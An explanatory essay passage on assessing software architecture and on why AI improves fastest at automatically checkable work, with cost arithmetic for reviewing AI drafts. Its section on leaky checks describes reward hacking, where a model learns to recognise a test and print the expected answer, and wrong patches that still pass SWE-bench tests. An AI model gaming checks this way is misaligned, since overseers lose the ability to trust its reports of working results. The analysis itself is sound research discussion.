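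- When a shop asks for a new payment method, two engineers can add it in three weeks.

Much of step 6, the analysis, is arithmetic. Suppose the single program works 99.95% of the time. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the program is down for about 263 of them. With separate services, a payment needs four of the five, because receipts can wait. If each of the four also works 99.95% of the time, and they fail independently, all four are working 0.9995⁴ ≈ 99.8% of the time, so payments are down for about 1,050 minutes a year.

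The number of engineers matters because they have to take turns releasing their changes. Suppose each engineer finishes two changes a week, and each change takes an hour to test and release. A single program can then release at most 40 changes in a 40-hour week. Twelve engineers would produce 24 changes a week, but 40 would produce 80, and with more than 20 engineers the queue would keep growing. If the program were split into five services, each would have its own queue.

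A single database can save a charge and the matching entry in the accounts together or not at all. With two separate databases, a fault between the two saves can leave one record without the other. If this happens to one payment in a million, staff have to sort out about nine payments a day, at a cost of perhaps $30 each.

| | One program | Five services | What the figures assume |
|---|---|---|---|
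| Time to answer a payment | 380 ms | 400 ms | The card network takes 300 ms, the company's own work 80 ms and each of four messages between services 5 ms |
| Outage per year | 263 minutes, $0.53 million | 1,050 minutes, $2.1 million | Each service fails as often as the whole program would, and independently |
| Changes per week with 40 engineers | 80, with room for 40 | 16 per service, with room for 40 each | Changes spread evenly, and each affects only one service |
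| Mismatched records | Almost none | 9 a day, $95,000 a year | One payment in a million goes wrong |

Kazman and colleagues want reviewers to finish the analysis with a list of risks, sensitivity points and tradeoff points. A sensitivity point is a parameter that strongly affects some quality attribute, as the reliability of each service affects the outage figure here. A tradeoff point is a parameter that affects two or more attributes differently. The number of services is one, because splitting the program further shortens the queues but lengthens the outages. A risk is an important decision that nobody has made yet, or one whose consequences nobody fully understands. For example, the architect may not have decided what the checkout should do when the fraud service is down. If it let payments through unchecked, a payment would depend on three services instead of four and outages would fall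 to about 790 minutes, but thieves might exploit the missing check.

In step 7 the whole group suggests further scenarios and votes on them. A maintainer might ask what would happen if a new country required the company to keep its citizens' payment data on local machines. If that scenario wins enough votes, the reviewers analyse the design against it in step 8, and they may find that a separate accounts service would be much easier to move. In step 9 they present their findings. They don't grade the design or predict its exact behaviour, which Kazman and colleagues say would be impossible so early because there is too little information.

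### Where the calculation ends

Based on the figures in the table, the single program looks like the better choice for now. But the largest difference, in outages, depends on the assumption that a small service fails as often as the whole program. A small service is simpler, so it may fail less often. If each of the four worked 99.99% of the time, outages would total 210 minutes a year, less than with the single program. The two designs would have equal outage time if each service worked about 99.9875% of the time. Nobody can measure the reliability of a service that doesn't exist yet, so the company has to ask someone who has watched similar teams build similar services.

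The figure for changes has the same weakness. Suppose that a change affecting two services takes an extra day of an engineer's time. If a quarter of the 80 weekly changes affect two services, the company loses 20 days a week, the work of four people. If half do, it loses the work of eight. The share depends on whether the architect's boundaries between services suit the features customers will want in two years.

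Suppose splitting the single program up later would cost $4 million. Starting with separate services would cost about $3.15 million more in outages over the first two years. Counting only those two costs, starting with the single program is cheaper if the company's chance of growing enough to need the split is below 3.15/4, or about 79%. If each service works 99.99% of the time, however, starting with separate services is cheaper whatever the chance of growth. The inputs are still guesses, but people can use the arithmetic to see which guess they should be arguing about.

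Kazman, Klein and colleagues follow the same order in *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (1998). They calculate performance and availability for three options, then criticise the options and look for sensitivities and tradeoffs.

Measurements and records can replace some of the guesswork. An engineer could write a rough version of two services in a day and measure how long a message between them takes. A model with records from a thousand companies that had split up their programs might well estimate how often small services fail more accurately than an architect who has seen five such companies. Those records would be hard to get, because they would have to include what each company decided, what it knew at the time and what happened over the following years. Even then, the model would have to work out which of those companies resembled this one. Records from other companies can't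 replace the stakeholders' votes, because they don't show how much this company should care about outages compared with new payment methods.

### A comparison with buildings

The difference between what a building code can check and what only use can show is easier to see than its equivalent in software. Before anyone builds a hospital, an inspector can compare the plans with rules about loads, fire exits and ventilation. But it isn't clear until the nurses move in whether they have to walk twice as far as they should. Software has some rules that can be checked in the same way. For instance, the card industry's security standard restricts how the payments company may store card numbers, but lets it have one service or fifty.

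Brooks also thought that software was harder to assess than buildings because it has no shape in space. A floor plan has the same shape as the building, so the client as well as the architect can notice a contradiction or a missing room. For software, one diagram can show which component calls which, another where the data goes and a third what happens in what order, but people find it hard to combine them into a single picture. Brooks also observed that the high cost of altering a building discourages owners from changing their minds. Software owners change theirs constantly, so a design that met their needs when the architect approved it may soon have to meet different ones.

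### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers have only recently begun to test how well AI can produce or assess designs. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies up to January 2024 on language models in software engineering, only 0.92% of which dealt with design. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that design results may be harder to specify and evaluate than code.

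The most informative test so far is R2ABench, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation*. It covers 68 projects, 17 from graduate courses and 51 from the code-sharing site GitHub. For each project, a model receives a structured list of requirements and must diagram the system's components and the relations between them. Li and colleagues tested four models, each on its own and inside each of three agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model work in several steps. Of 1,088 attempts, 866 produced a diagram that a computer could read.

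Depending on the set-up, the models' readable diagrams covered 67 to 85% of the components in a reference diagram, but they did far worse on the connections between components. Li and colleagues scored the connections with F1, which equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's connections that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's connections that the model found. A perfect score is 1, and the best set-up scored 0.18. The models' most common error was drawing connections that the reference didn't have. This matters because much of the design is in the connections. Both plans for the hospital contain a pharmacy and a central record, but they differ in what passes between the two.

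The score probably exaggerates the weakness. Li and colleagues found that 28% of a sample of 233 relations the models had missed couldn't be worked out from the requirements. But when they counted only relations that follow directly from the requirements, the overall score still reached only about 0.11. A reference diagram is also only one acceptable design, so a model loses points for a sensible alternative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no single executable oracle" for the task.

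They therefore added an AI judge, which rated each diagram from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as completeness and whether each element could be traced to a requirement. GPT-5 working alone scored best overall, with 3.9 for completeness but only 2.6 for traceability. The set-up that best matched the reference relations scored lower than GPT-5 alone on four of the five qualities, so resemblance to an existing design seems to be a poor proxy for quality, at least by this judge's ratings. By the judge's assessment, the diagrams also addressed only 49% of the requirements that most affect the architecture in the course projects, and 58% in the GitHub projects.

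Three people independently scored 272 of the diagrams, and the judge came within one point of their consensus 73% of the time. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, since a judge that gave every diagram a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. The three reviewers had about four years of development experience each, so the judge's agreement with them doesn't show that it would agree with a senior architect. All four models have also since been overtaken by newer ones.

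Models do much better on questions about architecture. For *SAKE*, Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam (2026) wrote 2,154 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as design patterns and quality attributes. Eleven models answered between 89 and 94% of them correctly. They were weakest at choosing a solution to meet a quality requirement, where they scored 90 to 100% on the shortest questions but 84 to 88% on the longest. Santilli and colleagues think longer questions are harder because they contain more plausible alternatives to rule out. A real project has many more than four alternatives, and nobody has marked one of them as correct. Santilli and colleagues describe the test as a check on knowledge that a good architect needs, so a high score doesn't show that a model can design a particular system well.

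*ArchBench* (Adnan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) collects five tasks from earlier research. In one, a model reads about a design problem and writes a record of the decision and the reasons for it. A program then scores the record by how closely its wording or meaning matches one that people wrote. A record with the opposite decision could still score well on wording, because "we will split the program" and "we will not split the program" share nearly all their words. In two other tasks, the model writes components or services, and the main check is whether they pass a project's tests. Adnan and colleagues accept that text similarity may miss architectural quality and that passing tests measures whether the code works rather than whether it is well designed.

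Developers seem to use AI mainly for the parts of design where these scores are encouraging. Wang and colleagues studied 291 conversations about software design that developers had with ChatGPT between May 2023 and January 2025 and shared on GitHub. In most, developers asked for knowledge or code, and most were more about details than overall structure. In a survey of 65 practitioners, respondents valued the models for finding information and catching design flaws early, but complained about long answers, faulty code and the models' need for project context. The conversations are old, and developers who share their chats publicly may not be typical.

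### What architects say

In July 2026, 22 people at EuroPLoP, a European conference on software design patterns, spent 90 minutes discussing what AI would leave for architects to do. van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) report the session in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* The group agreed strongly that people should keep making the architectural decisions, taking responsibility for them and writing the guardrails, the rules that human developers and AI agents have to follow. AI could prepare and compare options. One participant said their team didn't allow AI agents to edit its rules document, because it had to be short and precise.

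The participants wanted more oversight for more critical decisions, and they judged how critical a decision was by how uncertain it was and how hard it would be to change. By that standard, the payments company could let AI choose the layout of its receipts, but it should have an expert review how it records charges, because changing that after two years would mean converting billions of records.

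Much of the discussion concerned "harness engineering". The harness is everything around the model that controls what information it has, what it may do and how its output gets checked, such as the company's standards, automatic tests and monitoring. Some of this builds on existing practice, such as the automated architecture checks known as fitness functions. But the harness is itself a designed system, so a company that builds one to check designs has another design to check. As one participant put it, "whoever did the harness, did the architecture". The group knew of no good way to assess a harness. People can look at its output, but good output may only mean that the task was easy or the model was strong.

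The group also worried about "cognitive debt", the understanding that people lose when they accept decisions without thinking them through. Van Heesch and colleagues say it could build up when an architect accepts a plausible proposal without knowing the reasons for it, considers it too briefly to remember it, or approves so many requests that approval becomes a habit, as with cookie banners. If they are right, delegating to AI could erode the expertise needed to check its work. They haven't measured this effect, and they call for studies that follow architects over time.

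The session is weak evidence about what AI can or can't do. The participants chose to attend it at a conference for people who care about architecture, and they were giving opinions about the value of their own work. Of the 18 who answered a questionnaire, 12 were academics, only one rated themselves an expert architect, and the median experience in architecture was five years. One outspoken participant introduced the idea of harness engineering, and the moderators had based their questions on three earlier interviews. The claim about accountability is also a claim about what people ought to do. A lawyer in the group wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish", and would presumably still want one if AI designed better systems than people did.

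Some participants said they already delegated a lot. One said that Claude had agreed that a component should become a separate service and, after a short exchange, made the change itself. Another thought they could remain just as responsible for a component without knowing how it worked inside, as long as it was contained and its properties could be measured from outside. Companies have long bought components on that basis. The payments company could have AI design the whole receipts service without needing an expert to read the design, then measure how many receipts arrive within a minute and replace the service if too few do.

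This argument is strong for the receipts service and weaker for the accounts. The company can measure speed and outages from outside, but it may not notice a security hole until someone exploits it, and it learns how easy a service is to change only when it needs to change it. Someone also has to decide where one component ends and the next begins, which determines what can be measured separately. The payments company found this decision the hardest to calculate.

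Faster coding could weaken the case for expert assessment in another way. If AI can write both versions of the payments service in a week, the company can test them before choosing one. It could send both the same simulated payments, switch off machines at random and compare the results. That would show how quickly each version answers a payment and replace some of the guesses about outages with measurements. It wouldn't show how easily 40 engineers could keep changing either version through two years of customer requests, although if rebuilding stayed that fast, the company might not need to know in advance.

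## The argument from training: AI learns fastest what can be scored

A developer who wanted a model to learn to design payments systems would need some way of telling which of its designs were good. The argument from training begins with that need. It has four steps:

1. To improve through practice, a model needs a signal that separates its good attempts from its bad ones.
2. Automatic checks give that signal cheaply and in enormous quantities.
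3. For expert-validated work the signal has to come from experts, whose judgements are scarce and noisy.
4. Therefore AI improves faster at work that has automatic checks.

Experts are scarce compared with the amount of scoring that training requires. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a fairly small training run at Surge AI, a company that sells training data written by experts. In each of 108 rounds, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 programming tasks, and automatic checks scored all 13,824 attempts. If architects had to score the same number of designs and took an hour over each, the work would take about seven years of one person's working time and, at $150 an hour, cost about $2 million. A large AI company could easily pay that, and 128 architects working in parallel could finish a round in an hour.

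Delay is a worse problem than the fee. The rounds have to run one after another, because each round starts with the model trained in the previous one. If it took two years of use to find out whether a design was good, 108 rounds would take 216 years. So the developer has to reward designs that architects predict will work, and the model learns to produce designs that architects approve of.

### From hard-to-learn tasks to verifiable ones

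The economist Daron Acemoglu made an early version of the argument in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024. He called a task hard to learn if the right decision depends on many details of the context and a model has no objective measure of success to learn from.

Acemoglu built a forecast partly on this distinction. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 13% on tasks that made up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.65%. He estimated a rise of at most 0.66% over ten years, then lowered this to 0.53% because the early evidence of savings came from easy tasks.

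The ten years aren't up, so nobody can score the forecast yet. But AI can now do much longer tasks than it could when Acemoglu wrote. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reports that the length of coding task a model can complete half the time rose from 4 minutes of human work for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. That makes any estimate based on the models of 2023 look low. Progress on coding also fits the distinction between easy and hard tasks. But Acemoglu's definition of hard tasks combines two obstacles, dependence on context and the lack of a measure of success. The second may last longer, because developers can give a model more of the context but can't supply a measure that doesn't exist.

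Wei turned the distinction into a general claim in 2025. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei calls the relationship "proportional", which can't be literal because verifiability has no unit. Easy verification helps training because a fast and accurate check lets the algorithm make many adjustments, each based on good information.

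As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved them so far. He also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because researchers would then see fast progress mainly where they could measure it. Nobody has kept an equally good record of how quickly models improve at company strategy, for example. AI companies also had reasons besides ease of checking to concentrate on code, since they can sell it and use it themselves.

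Even with a good check, a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses training mathematically and finds that an approach that the model has no chance of producing at the start never appears later. Wei's law allows for this because it covers only solvable tasks.

Rare success is a problem too. If each attempt passes with probability q, all eight get the same score, and the model learns nothing, with probability

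q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

Mehta and colleagues calculate that this is 43% when q is 10% and 66% when q is 5%. They therefore gave partial credit for each requested feature that worked, but no credit if the model broke something that had worked before. Partial credit only helps if the expert who wrote the checks chose the right ones. Keles, a programmer whose writing Wei recommends, doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for a system.

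Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, puts the argument in terms of programming. Programmers have to spell out the rules of conventional software, so it automates what people can specify. In what Karpathy calls Software 2.0, a person sets an objective and training searches for a network that meets it. This automates what people can "verify", by which he means score automatically. In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy says the key is how far an AI can "practice" a task. The AI has to be able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

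A live payments system meets none of the three conditions. A simulated one meets the first two, but it can reward only what its designers thought to include.

In the version of Karpathy's post that MarketNews carries, he says that progress on other tasks has to come from imitation, which he considers weaker, or from skills generalising ("fingers crossed"). People had hoped for a more reliable method. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes rumours in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that could score work in any field, but nothing had come of them when the article appeared in 2026.

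Some failures don't fit this argument. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach) mentions models that are superb at code but give the wrong answer when asked whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. Anyone can check that answer, because the car has to be there to be washed. The models more likely failed because they had seen too little similar material in training.

Mineault and colleagues think missing data explains much of AI's unevenness. People rarely write down how they notice their own mistakes or change their approach. The paper proposes collecting more of this data, for instance by recording people who think aloud as they work. If they are right, a developer could improve a model's designs by training it on recordings of architects at work, without scoring any designs.

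### What a leaky check does

Step 2 assumes that the automatic check is right. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are good, and the check passes every good attempt but also 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are good and pass, and 95 of the 950 bad ones pass as well. Only 50 of the 145 rewarded attempts are good, or about 34%. If the check passed just 1% of bad attempts, the figure would be about 84%. In general, if a share g of attempts is good, and the check passes a share t of the good ones and f of the bad ones, then

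share of rewarded attempts that are good = gt / (gt + (1 − g)f)

The same check does much better on easy work. If half the attempts were good, even the check that passes 10% of bad attempts would give 91% of its rewards to good ones.

A model can improve even when two-thirds of its rewards go to bad work, depending on which bad attempts pass the check. If they pass at random, the average score is 0.145. The algorithm subtracts this average from each score, so each good attempt counts for +0.855 and a bad one for −0.045 on average. Good attempts become more common, and the share of rewards going to bad ones falls. Rad and colleagues find that a model keeps improving as long as t is greater than f, and that random errors mainly slow it down.

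Now suppose the 95 bad attempts all pass because they use the same trick, such as recognising the test and printing the answer it expects. The trick always scores 1, as a good attempt does, and starts out almost twice as common. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several approaches earn the full reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. The AI therefore learns to cheat, even though the check's error rate is still 10%.

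*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checks and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions in a set of maths problems, and the model's score still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under correct rewards. In another, the check accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model ended up with 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a sound check. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

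Models vary in how much random error they tolerate. One collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, but the tolerance can be high. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a programming experiment in which the check passed 30% of bad programs and failed 30% of good ones. The model's best average test score was 0.869, compared with 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, though each figure comes from a single run.

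A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. In the first example above, a pass would still count for 1, but a failure would count for −0.11. Bad attempts, which pass a tenth of the time, would then average about zero. The correction depends on the error rates staying the same, but they change once a model discovers a way to trick the verifier.

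Real checks fail in different ways. Gupta and Joshi found that programs for checking maths answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for instance over unusual notation, whereas software tests mostly err by accepting bad programs. On 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems, an automated attacker could produce a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. Error rates can also rise as the model being checked gets stronger, as when one AI checker without an answer key went from accepting 32% of wrong answers to accepting 83%.

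These results also bear on step 3, because random disagreement between experts wouldn't stop a model from learning. Suppose architects approved 60% of good designs and 40% of bad ones. The gap between those rates is a fifth of what it would be if their judgement were perfect. The number of judgements needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that gap, so the developer would need about 25 times as many, raising the bill from $2 million to $50 million. A shared weakness would be more dangerous than random disagreement. If the architects tended to approve any design with thorough documentation, the model could learn to write thorough documentation instead of producing good designs.

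### Learning without an automatic check

Besides scored practice, models learn from experts' writing and from examples of good work. They can also learn from human preferences. In that method, people choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is usually

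1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should therefore be preferred about 88% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new answers without further human judgements. Step 3 is therefore too strong, because a limited number of human judgements can produce an unlimited number of scores. The scores are still a proxy, and a model trained on them can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as it can with any other imperfect check.

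Developers can also train AI using scores based on experts' judgements. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes training a reward to recognise expert writing, and *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses rubrics written by experts.

Experts can also supply tasks instead of judging results. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, starts with experts' descriptions of their work process. A teacher might describe how to test a class on a unit, group the mistakes and explain them. Software then finds real files that fit the description, extracts facts from them, and writes tasks and scoring criteria based on those facts. The researchers produced 16,665 tasks in 40 professional fields this way and trained models to imitate recorded attempts at them.

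On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, one model's score rose from 45.5 to 73.6. But that model had little earlier training as an assistant or agent, so it may mostly have learned how to work with files and tools. A model that already had such training improved only from 79.4 to 82.4. The method also favours tasks whose results someone can check against facts in the files, and a question such as whether a hospital should keep a second patient list can't be checked that way.

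### Whether skill carries over

Researchers have tested Karpathy's hope about generalisation by training models on tasks that can be checked automatically and measuring them on other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and two others to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model.

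The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved at mathematics, as expected, and also at subjects it hadn't practised. Its score rose from 42.6 to 57.7 on hard science questions and from 29.7 to 40.6 on programming. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, rose from 45.7 to 53.2. For the copies trained to imitate solutions, that average fell to 21.1 and 29.0. So the training method can matter as much as the training data.

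Huan and colleagues also found that, for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the average percentage gain on the four tests was 29% as large as the percentage gain in mathematics. Nearly nine-tenths of that average gain came from the conversation test, on which the original model had scored only 10, and the score for following instructions barely changed. Like mathematics problems, all of these tests have right answers, so the results show skill spreading from one kind of checkable work to another.

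Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied work without right answers in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, several times with the same method and 5,000 prompts per run, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. They then tested the resulting models on mathematics with MATH500, a problem set, and on open-ended conversation with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's.

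| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Many academic subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Many academic subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

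Training the model on mathematics with an answer check improved its conversation a little under half as much as training it on conversation did. More training with an answer check didn't seem to close the gap. Other researchers trained a model this way on 46 times as many prompts, and it scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

The last row does not fit the argument from training well. The model trained on chat, without an answer key, did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics. A likely explanation is that these short runs mostly bring out abilities the model already had from earlier training on text, so almost any sensible reward will work. The mathematics score had already reached 76.4 with only 1,000 chat prompts. If this explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about the much longer training runs at the leading companies, where an answer check may matter more.

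The conversation scores also depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the scores for mathematics practice and chat practice fell to 8.9 and 21.9, though the order stayed the same. Scoring well in conversation is also very different from designing a payments system.

Surge AI's training run comes closer to professional work. After training on 1,700 programming tasks, the model improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on all six outside benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. On the benchmark with the longest tasks, where the model has up to ten hours to build a complete system, it went from finishing 1 task in 20 to 5 in 20. Mehta and colleagues compared transcripts from before and after training and found that the model had picked up better habits, such as keeping track of every requirement and deriving its tests from the request instead of from its own code.

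Architects need habits like these too. In earlier work, Surge AI trained a model on office tasks that involved no programming, and the model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Surge AI sells the kind of tasks it used, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

These gains don't carry over to every task. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) cites a study in which models trained to reason were sometimes worse at detecting parody than the models they started from. None of these experiments had experts judge whether a model had improved at work like architecture, and the argument depends most on ruling out that kind of transfer.

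### A lag in progress

The argument gives a good reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at work without automatic checks, but it doesn't show that the improvement will stop. If models improved at system design a third as fast as at programming, a gain that took two years in programming would take six in design. A permanent limit would require imitation, learned rewards and transfer all to stop producing gains before models reached the level of a competent architect, and the argument doesn't imply that.

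A company can use a model for design once the model is as good as the architects the company could hire, even if it is still much weaker at design than at proving theorems.

The argument is stronger for surpassing experts than for matching them. It is fairly clear how a model could reach architects' level by imitating them and learning from their approval. It is much less clear how it could go further, because an architect may well give a low score to a design better than any they know. A proof checker, by contrast, will accept a correct proof that no mathematician would have thought of.

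## The argument from cost: cheap output still has to be checked

Suppose a model learns to design payments systems as competently as most architects. A company that uses the model still has to find out whether each design is good enough before its engineers spend two years building on it. If only an expert can do that, the work costs at least the expert's fee, however little the design itself costs.

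### When delegation pays

Say an expert charges $3,000 for a design. An AI draft costs $20, and the expert charges $1,200 to review it. If the draft fails the review, the expert does the whole design for the usual $3,000. When a share p of drafts passes, a design costs on average

20 + 1,200 + 3,000(1 − p)

dollars. That is less than $3,000 only if p is above 1,220/3,000, or about 41%. If 80% of drafts pass, the average cost is $1,820, a saving of 39%. If they all pass, it is $1,220. So although the AI drafts a design for a 150th of the expert's price, the company can't cut its costs by more than about three-fifths while it reviews every draft.

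In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI estimated the time saved by a similar arrangement on real professional tasks. An expert reviews a model's draft and does the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. The experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt. When reviews and redone tasks were counted, GPT-5 made the experts 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. OpenAI's announcement said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster. Lijo (*Counting the Bandages*, 2026) calculates that review time alone would have limited the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times even if every draft had passed. More drafts would pass with today's models, but only quicker or fewer reviews could raise that limit by much.

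The company could also skip the review. Let f be the share of drafts that are bad, and suppose a bad design that nobody notices costs $50,000 in outages and rebuilding. On average, a design then costs 20 + 50,000f dollars without a review and 1,220 + 3,000f dollars with one, so skipping the review is cheaper when f is below about 2.6%.

The company should therefore use the expert from the start if more than 59% of drafts are bad, pay for reviews if between 2.6% and 59% are, and use the drafts unreviewed if less than 2.6% are. Greater reliability can thus remove the need for checking without making the work easier to check. Reviewing a design would take an expert and cost $1,200 whether the model fails 10% of the time or 2%, but at 2% the reviews would catch too few bad designs to be worth the money.

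These figures assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake, that the expert's own designs never fail and that the company knows what a failure would cost. If the reviewer caught only 70% of bad drafts, the company should skip the review at failure rates below 3.6%. The cost of a failure matters much more. If an unnoticed failure cost $500,000, the company should skip the review only at rates below 0.24%. If it cost $5,000, a review would never be the cheapest option. For a payments system, the cost could be anywhere in that range, and estimating it may take an expert.

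### Deciding how much to check

The company also has to know the failure rate, and the only direct way to learn it is to check some drafts. If the true rate is f, the chance that n drafts in a row are all good is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.6%, the company needs about 117 reviews with no failures, which would cost $140,000. If a failure would cost $500,000, the company needs more than 1,200 reviews, which would cost about $1.5 million. Even a model that failed just 1% of the time would have only a 31% chance of passing all 117 reviews. The drafts must all be for the same kind of work, and a company that needs one payments system will never commission that many.

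A reviewer doesn't have to choose between a full check and none. Lijo assumes that someone who spends V minutes looking for a flaw finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If a missed flaw costs c minutes of later work and a flaw found in time takes R minutes to fix, the best policy lets flaws through at the rate

κ / (c − R)

or at the AI's own error rate, if that is lower. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the rate is about 0.85%. It doesn't depend on how good the AI is until the AI gets below 0.85% by itself. Until then, a better model makes the work faster but no cleaner, because a sensible reviewer responds by checking less. Making flaws easier to find does reduce the number that get through. The result is exact only under Lijo's assumptions about how people search, but it holds approximately if the reviewer stops at the first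 flaw.

Trusting the AI too much can look like efficiency. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does can save about 12 minutes on a task but cause losses that leave everyone 33.5 minutes worse off overall. An employer that measures only how quickly people finish will reward that reviewer.

The person who decides whether to check may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose an employee at the payments company would have to do the $1,200 of reviewing and the $3,000 of redesign themselves, but a failure would cost them only the equivalent of $10,000 in lost bonuses and reputation. By the same arithmetic, they are better off skipping the review if the failure rate is below 17%. Between 2.6% and 17%, a review is therefore worthwhile for the company but not for the employee.

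*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically, without assuming that workers are lazy or overconfident. In this model, workers switch abruptly between doing a task by hand, delegating it with checks and delegating it without checks, so two people with almost the same ability to spot errors may behave very differently. A more accurate AI can even lower the quality of some workers' output, because it leads them to stop checking.

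### The two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They use "verify" for any check on whether a result is what people wanted, so the word covers validation too. They give each task a cost to automate, c_A, and a cost to verify, c_H:

c_A = H / (K(A + P)) and c_H = wt / S

In the first formula, H is roughly how much information it takes to get the task right, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a company's private knowledge. In the second, w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the result was right, and S is the expert's experience.

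Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automation. The cost of verification falls only if results appear sooner or experts become more efficient, but more efficient experts charge more. If an expert checks work twice as fast as a colleague but charges two and a half times as much per hour, each check costs 25% more.

A task is worth automating when c_A is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It is affordable to verify when c_H is below B, the most anyone will pay to have it checked. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share affordable to verify. The "verifiable share" is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The two conditions also divide work into four zones, which the table shows for an imaginary economy of 100 equally important tasks.

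| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 40 | Converting payments between currencies |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 30 | Drafting a company's five-year strategy |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 10 | Adjusting a machine by feel until a gauge reads correctly |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 20 | Winning the trust of a divided leadership team |

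In this example, AI can cheaply do 70 tasks and people can afford to check 50, so the gap is 20 percentage points and the verifiable share is 40%. The gap understates the problem, because 30 tasks are in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this zone is the measure that matters. They expect companies to automate tasks in the zone anyway, because a company gets the savings immediately and other people may bear much of the damage.

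They also expect the gap to widen, but don't estimate any of these quantities from data. The prediction follows largely from the formulas, because computing power can grow without limit in the first and doesn't appear in the second. The second formula also combines delay and expertise, though a slow check may not need an expert.

The zones also leave out how often the AI is wrong. If a company's drafts fail 2% of the time, a review would save it $940 on average, so that is the most it would pay for one. Since a review costs $1,200, the company's designs belong in the runaway risk zone, yet it is right to use them without one. Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this later in the paper, where they multiply the damage from unchecked work by 1 − τ, with τ measuring how well the AI's behaviour matches what people intended, so the damage would be zero if τ were 1.

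### Whether checking stays expensive

The pessimistic prediction holds only if the cost of human checking barely falls. Catalini and colleagues call this cost "biologically bottlenecked", but they also discuss several ways to lower it. For example, better monitoring can reveal a failure sooner, and tamper-proof records can show which data and tools an AI used. TiCoder's questions for users and proofs checked in Lean have already reduced the cost of some checking.

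If a review cost the payments company $300 instead of $1,200, a design that passed would cost $320, about a ninth of the expert's price. Reviews would also remain worth buying until the failure rate fell below 0.64%, so the company would catch more flawed designs.

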